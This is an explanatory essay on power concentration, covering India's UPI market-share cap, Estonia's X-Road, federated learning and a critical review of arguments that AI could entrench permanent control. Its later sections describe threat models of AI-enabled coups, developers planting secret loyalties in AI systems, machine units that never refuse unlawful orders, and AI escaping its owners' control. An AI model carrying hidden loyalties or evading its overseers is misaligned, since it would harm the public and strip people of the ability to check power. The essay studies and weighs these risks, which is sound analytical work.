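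Amazon, WhatsApp and several smaller companies planned to complain to NPCI in 2026 about how PhonePe and Google Pay sign up users and use their contact data, according to Eastern Eye's *Amazon and Meta challenge PhonePe and Google Pay's 80 per cent hold*.

### The 30 per cent cap

In November 2020 NPCI announced that no non-bank app could handle more than 30 per cent of UPI payments over any three months. Under its *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021), NPCI warns an app once its share reaches 25 per cent. Above 30 per cent, the app must stop accepting new customers, but existing ones can keep using it. NPCI can also grant temporary exemptions.

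Even strict enforcement would take time to work. If PhonePe's payments stopped growing, total UPI payments would have to rise by half before its share fell from 45.1 to 30 per cent. That would take just over two years at the 21 per cent growth rate recorded in the year to November 2026. Google Pay would reach 30 per cent in about four months on the same assumptions. Both would take longer if their existing customers made more payments.

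NPCI first gave the large apps until the end of 2022 to comply with the cap, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. By 30 November it still hadn't decided whether to enforce the cap. Business Standard's source thought that if a planned merchant fee remained on hold, another delay was likely, though probably a shorter one.

The fee would be 0.4 per cent on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21). NPCI postponed it two days before it was due to start in October, and CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* reports that NPCI will announce a new date separately. Supporters expect the income to help small apps attract customers, but most of it would go to the market leaders. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that the fee could bring apps up to $1.1 billion a year by March 2028, with about $900 million going to PhonePe and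 Google Pay, according to Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026).

### How easily can users leave?

PhonePe argues that a cap is unnecessary because anyone can enter the market and users can easily switch apps. It would benefit from having no cap, but recent figures partly support its argument. The two leaders' combined share fell by 8 percentage points in two years without an enforced cap. Two newcomers, Navi and super.money, together gained 5.5 per cent of payments within about two years of launching, according to Outlook Business's *PhonePe, Google Pay Combined UPI Market Share Drops Below 80%*. NPCI has helped smaller apps by approving more of them, and plans to give them some new features first.

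A customer who leaves PhonePe keeps her bank account and can pay the same people the same day through another UPI app. Unlike the students on TikTok, she doesn't need her friends to leave too. An NHS trust would find it much harder to leave Palantir. The leading apps' position should therefore be easier to reverse than lock-in to a private system, unless loans and other services make customers reluctant to switch.

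Estonians can't leave the population register in the same way. If they dislike how the state uses their records, they have to rely on the data tracker, courts and elections.

### Could other countries copy these designs?

Estonia is small, and after regaining independence in 1991 it had few old computer systems to replace. Its law forbids agencies from setting up separate databases to collect the same data, so they have to request it from each other. Everyone has a national identity number, which helps an agency find the right person's record. It would also make it easy to combine the records if a future government changed the law.

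India shows that a country doesn't have to be small or start from scratch to build a shared payment system. NPCI built UPI on top of an existing system for transfers between banks. Copestake and colleagues say cheaper mobile data and the spread of bank accounts and digital identity also helped UPI spread. In November 2016 the government suddenly withdrew the two most valuable banknotes in wide use, which pushed many people to try digital payments.

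In both countries, a public authority could make institutions follow common rules. The open standards that ministers have promised for England's health data would need similar backing, because suppliers gain little by making it easier for customers to leave.

### Would they work for AI?

X-Road works well for looking up data about one person, but training an AI model to recognise a rare disease might require a million patients' records. Collecting them all through X-Road would create the central copy that the system was designed to avoid.

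Hospitals can avoid pooling records by using a method called federated learning. A coordinator sends each hospital the same unfinished model. The hospital trains it on its own patients and returns only the model's adjusted numbers, which the coordinator averages. Suppose a hospital with 1,000 records changes one of these numbers to 0.4, and another with 3,000 records changes it to 0.8. If the coordinator gives each record equal weight, the new value is

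(1,000 × 0.4 + 3,000 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 0.7.

The coordinator then sends out the updated model, and the process repeats.

The records stay in the hospitals, but the coordinator may still control the model. It can decide what the model learns to predict, and it can charge for access or withdraw access. The hospitals could prevent some of this by agreeing at the start that each will keep a working copy of the model. The numbers the hospitals return can also reveal information about patients, and protecting against this often makes the model less accurate.

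UPI's common interface is easier to imitate for AI models that companies have already trained. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers switch between models, though they might still have to adapt their instructions and test the new model. OpenRouter is also a private hub, and no equivalent of India's central bank sets its rules.

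## From strong incumbents to permanent control: the argument and its weak points

Several of the attempts at control described so far failed because someone refused to comply. California officials counted ballots that the federal government wanted set aside, and an Estonian bank withheld its customers' statements and won in court. Even powerful governments depend on people who can refuse, but some researchers argue that AI could end this dependence and make a strong position permanent.

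Their argument has five premises:

1. Those in charge need the cooperation of workers, officials, soldiers and taxpayers.
2. AI will be able to do most of what these people do.
3. A few people or organisations will control the AI that replaces them.
4. Strikes, resignations and refusals will then have little effect.
5. No rival, at home or abroad, will be able to restore the balance.

The conclusion is that whoever is in control at that point could stay there. The argument for this needs all five premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 33 per cent.

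Permanence is also a demanding standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses "permanent disempowerment" only for a situation in which people have lost their influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it. Handing work to AI doesn't meet this standard if people can still decide to replace the AI.

### The Turing Trap: knowledge as bargaining power

The economist Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, starts with what workers know. Nobody can know enough to run even a medium-sized business alone, so an employer needs many people, and each can leave and take their knowledge with them. That gives them higher pay and some say in decisions. Once the knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and sell it. (The café model that Brynjolfsson later built with Hitzig works out when this favours central ownership.)

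Brynjolfsson distinguishes between AI that automates existing work and AI that augments people, letting them do things they couldn't do before. A builder with a bulldozer is worth more to an employer than one with a shovel, but a bulldozer that drives itself makes the builder easier to replace. A fully automated economy could still share its income widely, but the recipients would have little leverage if the people in control later decided to keep the money. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, a situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position. He sees a precedent in free trade, where economists proposed compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners went back on the bargain as they gained power.

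He thinks people can avoid the trap, partly because automation is not the most valuable use of AI. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of cheap pottery but no modern medicine. But he thinks too many people have reasons to automate anyway. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the tasks are possible, and managers see wages as their largest cost. American tax law also favours machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages but 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

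Brynjolfsson concedes that it can be hard in practice to distinguish augmenting people from replacing them. The same program might help a lawyer and replace her assistant.

### The intelligence curse: governments that no longer need taxpayers

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that governments and companies look after people for two reasons: people make them money, and people can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax.

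Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then to replace people higher up, because a firm that keeps its staff will lose to one that doesn't. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and schools would no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that nobody would have a financial reason to fund the schools. They also say the economy wouldn't need ordinary customers, because it could serve the aims of governments and the very rich, such as gaining territory or settling Mars.

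They compare this future to rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil. They think AI would be worse for citizens than oil, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices.

### Gradual disempowerment: competition without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone planning it. People steer the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate acts such as voting and boycotts, but *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* argues that these systems serve people mostly because people are useful to them. Organisations that replace people with AI gain an advantage over those that don't. A government might automate its civil service just to keep up with a rival country, and still end up needing its citizens less.

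The same could happen to culture. In the past, a belief that ruined communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such a belief going without human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* singles out this point for praise.

Economic growth could hide the change, because people might get richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions. Even the owners of AI could lose control. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave two precedents in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, but largely missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

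### AI-enabled coups: a small group acting on purpose

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine deliberate seizures of power, which they think could happen even in established democracies. A coup normally needs many helpers, and AI could reduce that number. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that others use. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves to gain an advantage in planning, persuasion and weapons.

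Davidson and his co-authors want developers to check their systems for hidden loyalties and prevent them from assisting coups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from several suppliers. An AI that refused unlawful orders could even take over part of soldiers' role as a check on power. But governments may not want to buy such a system, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests.

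Drago and Laine are less sure that AI would make coups easier. Fewer people would have to go along with an order, but programmers could build stricter limits into military systems than the habits and loyalties that restrain soldiers today.

| | What drives the change | Does anyone intend it? | How fast? | Who ends up in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Trap | Excessive rewards for replacing workers | No | Gradually | Owners of the technology |
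| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies no longer profit from people | Not necessarily | Gradually or suddenly, after AI can do most work | Governments and owners of AI |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition | No | Step by step | Possibly no human at all |
| AI-enabled coups | A small group's ambition | Yes | Possibly very quickly | That group |

The remedies differ too. Checking AI for hidden loyalties is meant to prevent coups, which changing the tax code wouldn't stop, but it would do little to keep ordinary competition from replacing workers.

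### Do rulers neglect people they don't need?

Oil states offer a partial test. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources, slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. Drago and Laine take these figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that credible threats of revolt pushed Oman and most other Gulf monarchies into building welfare states.

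Norway gets about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per inhabitant in a national fund. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised its finance ministry, cautions that it is hard to say how far countries in a different position could copy Norway. Drago and Laine also cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

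Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker. They mention its $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but those minerals have earned nobody any income, and the country has a long history of conflict. An online commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference.

Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy in general. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that it did not. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has harmed democracy since the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries from foreign companies. If the harm comes from state control, privately owned AI companies may have a different effect, because a government would still have to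 tax them.

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise. A government that needs its people less can more safely neglect them, but strong institutions or fear of revolt can prevent this. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because it could spot threats early and use drones against an uprising. A ruler who had made concessions could also withdraw them later. So far, surveillance has had a smaller effect. In China, police facial recognition seems to have reduced surges of protest but not ended them.

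### When soldiers refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that there is a limit to how badly a government can mistreat the groups its soldiers come from, and that soldiers can refuse orders. Whether a refusal works depends on what other soldiers do. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups, that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, because they want to avoid fighting each other. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters, but the army went in without him.

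An invented example shows how automation could weaken this check. Suppose an unlawful operation needs at least eight of an army's ten units, so three refusals would stop it. Each human unit has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do, while machine units never refuse.

| Machine units | Human units | Chance that refusals stop the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32% |
| 3 | 7 | 15% |
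| 5 | 5 | 6% |
| 8 | 2 | 0% |

The soldiers lose their veto completely when a fifth of the units are still human. In practice, one refusal might encourage others, making large-scale refusal more likely than the table indicates.

But people still have to maintain and supply the machines. If eight machine units depended on two maintenance crews, each indispensable and each with a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of stopping the operation would be 36 per cent, slightly higher than with an all-human army. Partial automation can therefore give more power to the few people who remain essential. The danger comes when those people become unnecessary or easy to replace.

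### Can AI do the work?

This premise depends most on forecasts. AI can already do many tasks, but organisations take time to reorganise around it, and the productivity gains that American executives reported for 2025 were small. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Brynjolfsson cites 2018 research that looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That finding is too old to be strong evidence about today's models, but it illustrates how one remaining task can keep a person in a job. A radiologist who no longer needs to read scans may still have to talk to worried patients.

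Wages may not give much warning of full automation. Drago and Laine use a simulation by Korinek and Suh, as do Kulveit and colleagues. If AI eventually takes over every task in the simulation, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If AI never manages some tasks, wages fall sharply but later recover. Rising wages today would therefore be compatible with either outcome.

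Researchers disagree even about the current trend in labour's share of income. Kulveit and colleagues say that workers have received a stable share of about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, while Brynjolfsson sees growing evidence that labour's share is falling.

The reader who questioned the Norway comparison also found it implausible that AI would stop improving at the point where it could do every job but was not yet dangerous. If it kept improving, its owners might lose control of it, which would be a different kind of disaster and would not leave today's leaders in charge.

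### Would a few people control it?

Companies that own AI compete with each other, and their prices have fallen fast, so a customer can often find another supplier.

Competition between owners doesn't protect workers, though. Ten rival carmakers could all replace their welders with robots, and having ten employers to choose from wouldn't help the welders. To keep their bargaining power, people would need AI that they control and can earn a living with, which is what Drago and Laine recommend.

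Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that open-weight models may fail to spread power if the best closed models stay ahead, or if people need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. They want journalists, researchers and other producers of information to negotiate jointly with AI companies. One writer has little leverage, because information is easy to copy, but a large group could hold back new work until it got better terms. This would work only while AI developers needed new human work and couldn't get it without permission.

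A company with the best AI doesn't automatically gain power over the state, because controlling software is different from controlling territory. Its data centres need land, electricity and chips, and a government can send police to them. The Pentagon could restrict Anthropic's business even while its forces were using the company's model. This limit offers less protection if the government itself controls the AI, and very little if machines do the policing.

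### Could law and elections act first?

Until AI can replace workers and soldiers, governments still need them, so voters can demand limits on AI, a share in its profits, or rules that keep people in charge of the army. Norway's experience with oil suggests that building strong institutions before the money arrives makes a large difference.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will reliably correct each other. Companies can use their wealth to change laws and opinions, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A remedy in one area can also create dependence in another. If the government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, people would have money but depend on the government for it. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to fund these payments might fall behind its competitors.

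These replies give reasons why laws might fail, but they don't show that failure is inevitable. Countries already tax companies at different rates, and the country with the lowest rate doesn't get all the business. Trustworthy AI advisers could also warn voters about policies that would leave them powerless. But a warning might not be enough if every country were afraid to act alone.

### Could anyone restore the balance?

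Permanent control by a few people is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition forces companies and countries to replace people. While they compete hard enough to force each other to automate, one of them can still overtake the leader. If one group wins so completely that nobody can challenge it, competition no longer forces it to replace people, so it would do so only by choice.

Kulveit and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't claim that any group would stay in charge. Drago and Laine argue that newcomers could no longer beat the rich, because the rich could buy AI that is better than any human talent. That would keep poor people from rising, but it wouldn't stop rich people, or powerful countries, from defeating each other.

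Drago and Laine also cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that all large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. If that is right, privilege can last a very long time in peaceful conditions. But those upheavals did happen, and nobody has yet shown that AI would prevent new ones. The leaders of an AI-enabled coup in one country would still not control other governments unless they also gained a decisive military advantage.

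### What the expert survey measured

The 18 per cent estimate from Saeri and colleagues covers catastrophic harm of very different kinds, which could include losses of more than $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy. It therefore doesn't measure the chance of permanent control. The estimate is an average, with a margin of error from 12 to 25 per cent.

The experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds, seeing each other's reasons after each one. When they were asked for their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included the centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the problem hard to reverse by technical means.

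The sample may have made the estimates too high. Some experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts estimated probabilities only for risks in their own areas of expertise, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts from Europe and North America made up 79 per cent of the panel. The experts also disagreed particularly strongly about catastrophic harm from centralised power, for which there are no historical rates to base estimates on.

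### What would count against each premise

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need people's cooperation | Good: refusals have stopped coups, and some oil states neglect their people | Rulers with little need for workers or taxpayers treat them well without strong institutions or fear of revolt |
| AI can replace most of these people | Partial, and mostly a forecast | Years after AI matches human experts, essential work still needs many people |
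| A few will control the AI | Mixed: few chip suppliers, but many model developers | Ordinary people can run nearly the best AI on equipment they control |
| Refusals will lose their force | Weak so far | Strikes and refusals still succeed in highly automated services and armies |
| No rival will restore the balance | Almost none | Leading companies keep losing their position, and voters keep removing governments in highly automated countries |

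Drago and Laine propose the make-up of government revenue as an indicator. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue. They expect the curse to be taking hold when taxes on AI companies make up as large a share as resource income does in Norway, Congo (about a third) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). But Norway would meet this criterion even though it looks after its people very well. A better test would also measure whether schools, health care and political rights get worse as governments depend less on taxing workers.
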